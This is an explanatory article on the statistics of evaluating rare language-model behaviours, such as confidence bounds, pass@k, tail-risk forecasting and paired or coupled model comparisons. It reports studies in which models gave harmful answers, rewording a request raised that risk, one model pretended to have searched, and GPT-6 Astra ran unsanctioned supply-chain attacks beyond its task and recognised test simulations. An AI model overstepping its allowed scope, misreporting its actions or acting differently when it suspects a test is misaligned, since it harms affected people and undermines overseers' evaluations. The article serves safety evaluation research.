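For a fixed number of answers, an evaluator has the best chance of finding a rare behaviour by using a new prompt for each answer. The chance that *k* samples of a random prompt all miss the behaviour is the average of (1 − *p*)ᵏ over prompts, where *p* is a prompt's probability of producing it. This is at least (1 − *m*)ᵏ, the chance that *k* different prompts all miss it, where *m* is the average of *p*. The two are equal only when every prompt has the same probability. With 100,000 answers, the chance of exposing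 the trigger model rises from 9.5% with 100 prompts to 63% with 1,000 and 99.995% with 10,000.

As with estimates of an average rate, new prompts may cost more than new samples, and near-copies of old ones add little.

As with cases A and B, one sample per prompt can't distinguish the two models. Over 100,000 different prompts, each would produce about 100 occurrences. The evaluator can then sample those 100 prompts once more. The trigger model will repeat the behaviour on all of them, while the uniform model has about a 10% chance of repeating it on at least one. This takes 100 extra answers and shows the developer whether to look for something the prompts have in common.

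### What zero occurrences can rule out

An evaluator who sees no occurrences of a behaviour in *n* independent answers can still calculate an upper bound on its rate. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate *p* at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing no occurrences, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. With 1,000 answers, the bound is about 0.3%, so the behaviour could still occur about 3,000 times in a million answers.

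What the bound applies to depends on how the evaluator chose the prompts:

| Evaluation with no occurrences | Quantity | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One prompt, 1,000 samples | That prompt's response probability | 0.3% |
| 1,000 random prompts, one sample each | Average rate over all similar prompts | 0.3% |
| 100 random prompts, 1,000 samples each | Average rate over those 100 prompts | 0.003% |
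| 100 random prompts, 1,000 samples each | Average rate over all similar prompts | 3% |

The last two rows describe the same evaluation, but their bounds differ by a factor of a thousand. If the behaviour might depend on triggers, a thousand samples of one prompt may be no more informative than a single sample. Without an assumption about how the response probability varies across prompts, the evaluator can therefore count only the 100 prompts as evidence about other prompts.

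OpenAI has tested models on a very large number of prompts, with one answer to each. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more, and their audit after release found none. By the 3/*n* rule, zero occurrences in 100,000 conversations would give a bound of that size. They warn that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Its chance of appearing is about 10%.

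These bounds assume that the grader catches every occurrence. If it catches only half, the bound doubles. They also assume that the test resembles real use. Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, and a confidence bound doesn't account for those differences.

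### Success over many attempts

Researchers who let a model attempt the same problem repeatedly use a measure called pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, averaged over problems. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) writes it as

pass@k = 1 − average of (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ

where *p*ᵢ is the chance of solving problem *i* in one attempt. With one attempt, pass@k is just the average success rate. With many attempts, the model has almost certainly solved the easier problems already, so further progress depends on the problems with a small *p*ᵢ.

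*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) illustrates this with two sets of three coding problems. The table shows how their pass@k changes.

| Success probabilities | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001, 0.7, 0.9 | 53% | 67% | 70% | 88% |
| 0.05, 0.1, 0.25 | 13% | 67% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |

The set with the much lower average catches up at about ten attempts and then leads, because none of its problems is nearly impossible.

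Over a large collection of problems, the shape of the distribution near zero determines how fast the remaining failures disappear. Suppose the density of success probabilities near zero is approximately *c* · *p*ᵅ⁻¹. After many attempts, only problems with *p* around 1/*k* or lower are likely to remain unsolved. Substituting *p* = *z*/*k* turns (1 − *p*)ᵏ into approximately exp(−*z*), and the remaining factors contribute 1/*k*ᵅ, so

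1 − pass@k ≈ *c* · Γ(α)/*k*ᵅ

where Γ(α), the gamma function, doesn't depend on *k*. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that failures decline in this way if and only if the distribution has this form near zero. An earlier paper, *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024), obtained such a decline by assuming that failure probabilities follow a beta distribution.

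Two sets of problems with the same average success probability can therefore need very different numbers of attempts. If every problem has a success probability of 0.5, seven attempts leave fewer than 1% unsolved. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share unsolved after *k* attempts is 1/(*k* + 1), which reaches 1% only after 99 attempts. To predict the effect of retries, an evaluator needs enough samples per prompt to measure the low probabilities, even though new prompts are better for finding triggers.

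### Harmful answers after thousands of samples

The same measure applies to safety if a "success" is a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests without any tricks to get around refusals. They took one greedy answer (temperature 0) and 10,000 samples at temperature 1 for each request. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 1.6% to 64% for Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 0.3% to 18% for Olmo 3 7B. With few samples per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B, but after about 1,000 samples the order reversed.

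These measures are very sensitive to grading errors. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then after 10,000 samples per request it would have flagged at least one answer for about 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Olmo's 18% suggests that the judge was usually more accurate than this, but it may still have wrongly flagged some of the rarest "harmful" answers.

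Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to measure low probabilities with fewer samples. They altered each model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model, and then corrected for the change. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original model and 1 in 10 in the altered one, each one sampled from the altered model counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

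Another model also wrote 25 ordinary paraphrases of almost every request. Some paraphrases changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen 2.5 7B, the probability rose from 0.0002 to 0.45. A user who rewords a refused request may therefore succeed even when resending the original would almost never work.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

A developer may want to know how bad the worst prompts in deployment will be before any of them has appeared in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, proposed a way to forecast this. They start with each query's elicitation probability, which is its response probability for an unwanted behaviour, and define three measures of risk. The table applies them to 1,000 random prompts:

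| Measure | Definition | Uniform model | Trigger model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-query risk | Highest elicitation probability among the queries | 0.001 | 1 with a 63% chance, otherwise 0 |
| Behaviour frequency | Share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, here 0.5 | 0 | 0.1% on average |
| Aggregate risk | Chance of at least one occurrence when each query gets one answer | 63% | 63% on average |

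Jones and colleagues use the highest elicitation probabilities in the test, which are informative even if no sampled answer was harmful. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of queries with a higher score. Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large or very small observations, suggests that the upper end of this plot is often close to a straight line, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

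Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. With a straight line, it falls by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so one query in 10,000 should have a probability above about 0.002, and one in 100,000 above about 0.017.

The main experiment used 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemical or biological information. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. Each forecast used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to predict the risk of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasting method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, was compared with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

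| Worst-query forecasts | Line through the highest scores | Log-normal method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The new method was clearly better, and its forecasts were too low less than half as often, which matters because a low forecast gives false reassurance. Its forecasts were usually informative but occasionally very wrong. They were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than 3.5 powers of ten on average.

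It had a larger advantage for the other two measures. With 1,000 test queries, its average error was 0.76 powers of ten for behaviour frequency, compared with 4.04 for the log-normal method, and 1.3 for aggregate risk, compared with 2.5.

To save computation, Jones and colleagues usually used a proxy for these elicitation probabilities. They measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, although a model could give the same information in many other ways. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 complete answers per query and checked for the keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability would exceed 0.5. They also tested whether different system prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. Their predictions of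 the highest probability had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method.

All the models date from 2024, and the forecasts covered at most a few hundred thousand queries, far fewer than a large service receives. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. That assumption fails when an attacker changes tactics after each refusal or when users find new applications for the model.

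### When the forecast fails

Even when test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, the test may happen to miss a rare kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the probability of this. If a share ε of prompts is of the rare kind, the chance that *M* test prompts include none of them while *N* deployment prompts include at least one is

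(1 − ε)ᴹ · [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ]

For the trigger model with 100 test prompts and 10,000 deployment prompts, this is about 90%. Every prompt in such a test has an elicitation probability of zero, so there is no upward trend to extrapolate.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecast on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. For eleven Qwen and Gemma models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, they measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven. At the deployment size where each forecast did worst, the highest actual probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. These forecasts used only 44 test prompts, less than half as many as in the smallest set in Jones and colleagues' main experiment.

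More test prompts did not solve the problem. In another experiment with a similar measure and one small Qwen model, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, nearly right with 5,000 and too high with 25,000. For most other quantities Schwarzer and Niekum measured on WildChat, such as reply length, the forecast was too high on average. A developer therefore can't correct the forecasts by always adding the same safety margin.

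Their own solution is to fine-tune the model until the forecast fits it. In a game where a small Qwen model had to protect a password, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made leaks far less likely. Their first attempts on toxic WildChat prompts ruined the models' ordinary replies, many of which became strings of asterisks. A gentler version kept almost all replies normal and cut the squared error 3.2-fold.

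Angell and colleagues replaced the proxies with their importance-sampling estimates of harmful answers. From 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases, they accurately predicted the worst-case risk among the other 70%. This was easier than forecasting a real deployment, because the second set was only about twice as large as the first. If they divided the paraphrases individually, as their description suggests, nearly every request also had versions in both sets. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another way to estimate very low probabilities and suggests using the results in Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

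Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for extremely long or repetitive replies across different prompts instead of across repeated answers to the same prompt. They use greedy decoding, so only the prompt varies. Their method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme replies, generates variations of them and repeats the process. If each round keeps the top tenth, four rounds reach the most extreme 1 in 10,000. The method produced estimates with as few as 200 model calls, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eshra and colleagues say that, because the prompts are artificial strings of tokens, the results do not estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

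Importance sampling on a fixed set of prompts could measure the uniform model's probability of 0.001, but it would miss the trigger model's behaviour if the set contained no triggers. A search with greedy decoding would normally miss the uniform model's behaviour, because greedy decoding rarely selects an answer with a probability of 0.001. The search could find the trigger model's triggers more efficiently than random testing only if prompts similar to a trigger produced milder versions of the behaviour, which could guide the search.

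## Comparing two models whose answers vary

Evaluators often want to know whether one model shows a behaviour more often than another. Each model's observed rate contains noise, so the gap between two rates is normally less certain than either rate. Giving both models the same prompts can remove much of the noise from the gap.

### Shared prompts and the variance of a difference

If *x* and *y* are the two observed rates, the variance of the gap between them is

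Var(*x* − *y*) = Var(*x*) + Var(*y*) − 2 · Cov(*x*, *y*)

The covariance is positive when the two rates tend to be too high or too low together. It is zero if each model gets its own random set of prompts. If both models get the same prompts, a set that happens to contain many alarming requests raises both refusal rates, and this shared error cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other.

Statisticians call this a paired comparison. With *n* shared prompts and *k* samples of each prompt from each model, the variance becomes

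Var(*x* − *y*) = *D*/*n* + (*W*₁ + *W*₂)/(*nk*)

Here *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the models' within-prompt variances, and *D* is the variance across prompts of the difference between their response probabilities. A feature of a prompt that raises both probabilities equally adds nothing to *D*.

Suppose two models each have a rate of about 0.2, a between-prompt variance of 0.12 and a within-prompt variance of 0.04, like the model in the earlier example, and their response probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 across prompts. *D* is then 0.12 + 0.12 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.12, or 0.024. The table shows the results for 100 prompts per model. The last column is 1.96 standard errors, the gap at which the difference would be significant in a conventional test.

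| Design | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for significance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different prompts, one sample each | 0.057 | 11 points |
| Different prompts, ten samples each | 0.050 | 10 points |
| Same prompts, one sample each | 0.032 | 6 points |
| Same prompts, ten samples each | 0.018 | 3.5 points |

For a single model with these variances, ten samples per prompt hardly improved the estimate. In the paired comparison they cut the standard error almost in half, because the shared prompts have already removed most of the between-prompt noise and sampling noise makes up most of the rest. (A true difference equal to the figure in the last column would still reach significance only about half the time, so an evaluator should plan for a smaller standard error than the table suggests.)

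To estimate the standard error of the average difference between the models, the evaluator can subtract one model's rate from the other's on every prompt and divide the standard deviation of these *n* differences by √*n*. This doesn't require knowing *D* or the correlation. Clustered standard errors are needed here too if the prompts are related.

With one sample per prompt, only the prompts on which the models disagree matter. Suppose one model refuses 24 of 100 prompts and the other refuses 16. If they both refuse the same 10 prompts, then only the first model refuses another 14, and only the second refuses another 6. Wang shows that the usual tests then reduce to dividing the gap, 14 − 6 = 8, by √(14 + 6) = 4.5. This gives a z-score of 1.8, meaning that the gap is 1.8 standard errors. If the models never refused the same prompt, the gap would still be 8, but the z-score would be 8/√40,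 or 1.3. The strength of the evidence therefore can't be calculated from the two totals alone.

### Noise in a hundred thousand comparisons

Wang measured paired noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests of correctness. The method, which Wang calls all-pairs comparison, compares every model with every other model on each test. Where there are several answers per question, it also separates question noise (the *D* term) from sampling noise (the *W* terms). It gives an error for each pair because the noise in the gap between two models' scores depends on how alike the models are, and a leaderboard's error bar for a single model does not account for that similarity.

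On most tests, with one answer per question, the paired standard error was close to the standard error of one model's score. The beta distribution that Wang fitted to question difficulty explains this. Under that distribution, half of a score's total variance, *p*(1 − *p*), comes from differences between questions and half from variation in answers to the same question. If two models have the same response probability on every question, the between-question halves cancel and the two within-question halves add up to *p*(1 − *p*).

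Wang also found that sampling noise usually exceeded question noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, the standard error from question noise was typically less than half that from sampling noise. Wang attributes this to current models being similar, because developers train them on similar data with similar methods, and models with similar overall scores tend to do poorly on the same questions.

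As a result, pairing and averaging work much better together than separately. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

| Method | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for significance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
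| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Published comparisons often use only the first row of the table. Meta's report on Llama 3 gives confidence intervals of about 7 points either way for single models, so by that method two models would have to differ by about 10 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

In a second example, Wang compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. Both runs began from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. An unpaired test found no meaningful difference between them. A paired test with one answer per task gave a z-score of 1.7, just short of significance. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. If sampling had caused all the noise and the gap between the runs had stayed the same, averaging five results would have multiplied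 the z-score by √5, giving 3.8, so the increase is close to the largest possible. However, the five checkpoints are slightly different versions of each model, so the 3.5 describes a stretch of training rather than one finished model.

Small advantages on several tests can also add up to a significant one. Wang suggests adding the z-scores and dividing by the square root of the number of tests. Three tests with z-scores of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.4 would give a combined z-score of 4.1/√3, or 2.4, which is significant although none of the three is significant alone. This works only if the errors on the different tests are unrelated.

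Averaging many answers per question can make a difference between two models statistically significant even when it is too small to matter. In one of Wang's examples, one model answers each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly with probability 0.60 and another with probability 0.61. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, which is too large to detect a 1-point lead. With enough answers per question, an evaluator can detect the second model's lead, however small it is. But if the product takes a majority vote over many answers, both models will be right nearly every time and the lead will disappear. An evaluator should therefore decide in advance how large a difference would matter for a given use.

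The size of the gain also varies. On multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guess, Wang found paired noise close to what unrelated answers would give, because a question's difficulty doesn't affect guesses. At low temperatures, question noise can exceed sampling noise, in which case averaging repeated answers helps less. Evaluators who measure the two kinds of noise themselves have to correct for chance differences between observed rates, as with the intraclass correlation. On MATH500 with five answers per question, Wang's uncorrected estimate of paired question noise had a typical error of about 70%, and using more questions did not fix it. Wang's data cover only correctness, not refusals or other propensities.

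### Answers generated with the same random numbers

Comparing two models on the same problems removes variation from shared difficulty but not from each model's sampling. Suppose an evaluator unknowingly compares two identical copies of a model, each of which solves a problem with probability 0.5. If the copies sample independently, exactly one of them succeeds in half of all paired attempts, and the evaluator may need a great many attempts to conclude that they are equally good.

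Nina Corvelo Benz and colleagues use this example to introduce coupled generation in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. If both copies sample with the same random numbers and round identically, they compute the same logits, add the same Gumbel noise and always produce the same answer, so the evaluator sees no spurious gap between them.

Coupling changes which answers the evaluator compares with each other, but not how often either model gives any particular answer. With a suitable implementation, running both models with the same seed is enough to couple them and requires no extra computation.

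For a given prompt, coupling lowers the variance of the gap by twice the covariance between the two outcomes. That covariance is zero when the models sample independently. Suppose one model refuses a prompt with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.4, and that each reply is a single token meaning "refuse" or "comply". With the same noise, the second model refuses whenever the first does, and also in a further 10% of draws:

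| Sampling | How often the outcomes differ | Variance of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 46% | 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.45 |
| Coupled | 10% | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |

The coupled comparison needs only a fifth as many samples for the same precision.

Benz and colleagues prove that coupling always helps in cases like this one, with two possible single-token replies, provided the sampler has a property called counterfactual stability. Roughly, this means that raising the probability of the token the sampler picked would not change the pick. The Gumbel method has this property. With more than two possible tokens, their proof covers only the Gumbel method and requires the two models' probabilities to be sufficiently close. They have no such proof for longer answers.

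The experiments covered Llama models of three sizes and three copies of the largest, compressed by storing its weights with less precision. On MMLU's college computer science questions, coupling the models with 1 and 3 billion parameters gave an equally accurate comparison with 40% fewer samples. The saving reached 75% for the most similar models. For very different models, the outcomes were almost uncorrelated and coupling made no difference.

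The models in the MMLU experiment answered with a single letter, so reading the token probabilities could have replaced sampling. Coupling is more useful for longer answers, and Benz and colleagues report similar results on GSM8K (mathematics problems) and HumanEval.

Coupling leaves the *D* term unchanged. In the example with 100 shared prompts, removing three quarters of the sampling variance would lower the standard error with one sample per prompt from 0.032 to 0.021. Four independent samples per prompt would do the same.

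### When two models cannot share their luck

The method assumes that both models use the same token vocabulary, because each noise value belongs to a particular token. Models from one family usually share a vocabulary, while those from different companies usually don't. Benz and colleagues suggest converting both models into ones that generate text character by character, but the available conversions are approximate, which could change how the models compare.

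Long answers weaken the coupling even between similar models. If one reply begins "Sure, here" and the other begins "Here", each model then continues a different text, and the noise for the tenth token affects a different point in each sentence. The same noise may then have unrelated effects on the two replies. Agents' runs diverge further because early actions also change the environment.

An outside evaluator usually can't set the random numbers a hosted model uses. The evaluator could sample the tokens separately, but would need the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every step. Benz and colleagues propose that providers use coupling internally or share the probabilities with evaluation platforms. At present, coupling is most clearly useful in a developer's own tests of whether compressing a model or retraining it slightly has changed its behaviour.

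### Rankings that change with unlimited samples

Coupled and independent sampling converge on the same gap between two models' average scores, but they may give different win rates. A win rate is the share of comparisons a model wins when a judge compares one answer from each model, and it depends on which answers the judge sees together.

Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two prompts, where every answer is either good or bad and two equally good answers count as a tie. The table adds each model's average probability of a good answer.

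| Model | Good answer, prompt 1 | Good answer, prompt 2 | Average | Win rate, independent | Win rate, coupled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.1545 | 0.0525 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.690 | 0.1568 | 0.0225 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.695 | 0.1623 | 0.0300 |

Independent sampling ranks the models 3, 2, 1, while coupled sampling ranks them 1, 3, 2. Both rankings are based on exact win rates, so more samples would not make them agree.

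On prompt 1, model 3 beats model 1 when its answer is good and model 1's is bad. With independent sampling, this happens in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of comparisons, and model 1 wins 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. With coupled sampling, model 3's answer is good whenever model 1's is, so model 3 wins 10% and model 1 wins none. Coupling lowers each model's win rate by 20 percentage points, turning those wins into ties, and the gap between the models stays at 10 points.

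Coupling turns more wins into ties for some pairs of models than for others, which changes the ranking. Models 2 and 3 have similar, uncertain results on both prompts, so they often beat each other by luck. Model 1 always succeeds on prompt 2, where none of its wins are lucky. Coupling therefore removes more wins from models 2 and 3 than from model 1.

The reversal in this example depends on giving no credit for ties. If a tie counted as half a win, a model's score against another model would be 0.5 plus half the difference between its probability of a good answer and the other model's, under either sampling method. Both methods would then rank the models 1, 3, 2, matching the averages in the table.

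Counting ties as half a win does not always solve the problem. Suppose two models each begin their replies with one of the same three words, chosen with equal probability. After these words, the first model's answers are poor, fair and good respectively, while the second model's are fair, good and poor. The models are equally good overall, and with independent sampling each wins a third of the comparisons. With coupled sampling, both always begin with the same word, and this pairing alone makes the second model win two thirds of the time.

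Benz and colleagues conclude that a model's apparent advantage in existing evaluations may be "confounded by the randomness inherent to the generation process". Confounding normally means that an outside factor favours one side, as when one group of patients is younger than the other, but independent random draws favour neither model. With enough samples, the independent win rate correctly measures how often a judge shown one fresh answer from each model will prefer the first. This is the relevant quantity for a public leaderboard, because users of two separate products receive independent answers.

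The coupled win rate is more relevant to a developer who wants to know how often a change to a model makes an answer worse under the same random draws. In either case, the evaluator should report how ties are counted and whether the answers were coupled.

The practical effect was small in their own experiment. GPT-4o judged the six Llama models' answers to 500 questions people had asked chatbots, with ten seeds per question. With independent sampling, the 8-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit compressed copy tied for first place, with win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With coupled sampling, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, which put the original clearly ahead. The other four models kept their places.

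### One trained model or a training method

A company choosing between two models only needs to know how the finished models behave, but a developer deciding whether a new training method reduces refusals needs to know what would happen if it trained another model the same way.

Sampling more answers from a trained model can't average out the effects of its training seed. Suppose that models trained by one method have refusal rates with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points from run to run. The difference between two such models then has a standard deviation of 3 × √2 ≈ 4.2 points. If a developer trains one model by each of two methods and finds a gap of 6 points, a million answers may be enough to prove that the two models differ. But the gap is weak evidence that the methods differ, because it is only 1.4 times the standard deviation expected between two runs of one method.

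Training more models reduces the training part of the standard error, which is 3 × √(2/*r*) points with *r* models per method, or 1.9 points with five models each. Adding prompts doesn't help in the same way, because a training seed can shift a model's behaviour on many prompts at once. Wang notes that this is why the usual formula for estimating sampling noise from individual questions fails for training seeds.

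Wang also compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seeds. If seeds made no real difference, about 5% of the pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. More than 5% did on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, but fewer than 5% did on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a text. So on some tests, two models trained in the same way can differ by more than the noise in the test. Wang compared how often the models answered correctly, so the results don't show how much training seeds affect refusals or harmful behaviour.

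The same caution applies to the SWE-bench example. Its z-score of 3.5 is good evidence that one training run was ahead of the other during those five checkpoints. But each method had only one run, and a run's five checkpoints share almost all of their training history, so they are not five independent tests of the method.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a comparison that raises most of these issues. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) placed OpenAI's models in simulated cybersecurity tests where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. They measured how often a model attacked software projects outside the task, with OpenAI's safeguards against such activity switched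 off. Other language models simulated all the tools, so no real systems were at risk.

GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Souly and colleagues used 100 scenarios written by a language model and ran each one five times, for at most 500 runs per model.

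The five runs of a scenario may resemble each other, so the uncertainty depends on how strongly they do. The two extremes are easy to calculate:

| Assumption about the five runs of a scenario | Standard error of the gap | z-score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent of each other | 2.3 points | 9.9 |
| Always the same outcome | 5.2 points | 4.4 |

Even in the second case, a 95% confidence interval for the 22.9-point gap would run from about 13 to 33 points, so sampling noise is not a plausible explanation for it. If both models tended to misbehave in the same scenarios, the correct interval would be narrower still.

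The choice of scenarios doesn't explain the difference between the models either. Souly and colleagues chose ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most in early testing and used them for several detailed analyses. Astra took unsanctioned actions in 26 of 50 runs of these scenarios with the standard instructions. Even if all 26 counted as completed attacks in the overall figure, Astra's rate in the other 90 scenarios would still be about 27%. Results from the ten scenarios alone would exaggerate the difference, because they were chosen for Astra's misbehaviour.

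The comparison is strong evidence that the two versions behave differently in scenarios like these. It doesn't show how often either version would produce the behaviour in ordinary use, because the instructions for writing the scenarios included advice on what was likely to provoke it.

The gap may reflect skill as well as willingness. Each run was limited to 200 turns, and models sometimes got stuck at an early stage of an attack until they ran out of turns. A more capable model would therefore complete more attacks even if both models started equally many. Astra appears to be much more capable at such work. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a later AISI test in which the models were told to break into a simulated company network. Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol failed every time. The test used only one network, so it is stronger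 evidence about that network than about others.

The wording of the task also had a large effect. When Souly and colleagues added one line to the ten selected scenarios, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, Astra took unsanctioned actions in 4 of 49 runs (8%), down from 26 of 50 (52%). This drop is larger than the 23-point gap between the two models under the standard instructions. That gap applies only to those instructions, so an evaluator would have to test both models again to measure the gap under clearer ones.

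The models also reacted differently to the test setup. In the ten scenarios, Astra asked permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, while Sol never asked. The software answered every question with the same automated message, which told the model to proceed using its best judgement, and Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs. A person who answered "no" might have lowered Astra's rate without affecting Sol's.

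Astra may also have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. Souly and colleagues regard this as the main limitation and think it may have caused some of the unsanctioned behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) left Astra out of some experiments in their eight-model follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, because it recognised the simulation too often. They also found that models which suspect a test of their own alignment generally do not attack. The net effect on the gap is hard to predict, because a model may be more willing to attack targets it thinks are unreal but less willing to attack if it thinks researchers are judging its conduct.

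The rate was 0% for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, so the rate rose over three releases. That rise doesn't establish that OpenAI's newer training methods generally produce more of this behaviour, because each figure comes from a single version of a model and nobody has repeated the training.

In OpenAI's own tests, the two models came out in the opposite order. In Astra's system card, OpenAI describes the model as better aligned than Sol and reports that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of internal programming tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks. If the flags are independent, this gap is also too large to be chance, with a z-score of 39/√107, or 3.8. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI reports that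 Astra was less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in simulated browsing and office work.

These results can all be correct, because each describes a different set of prompts. Which model causes more incidents overall depends on the mix of tasks. Astra had about 7 fewer flags than Sol per 10,000 tasks in OpenAI's simulation, but about 2,300 more completed attacks per 10,000 runs in AISI's. If both differences carried over to real use, and a flag and an attack counted equally, Astra would cause more incidents than Sol once more than about 1 task in 320 resembled AISI's scenarios. The threshold could be much higher for the deployed product, because OpenAI's safeguards are designed to block such attacks.
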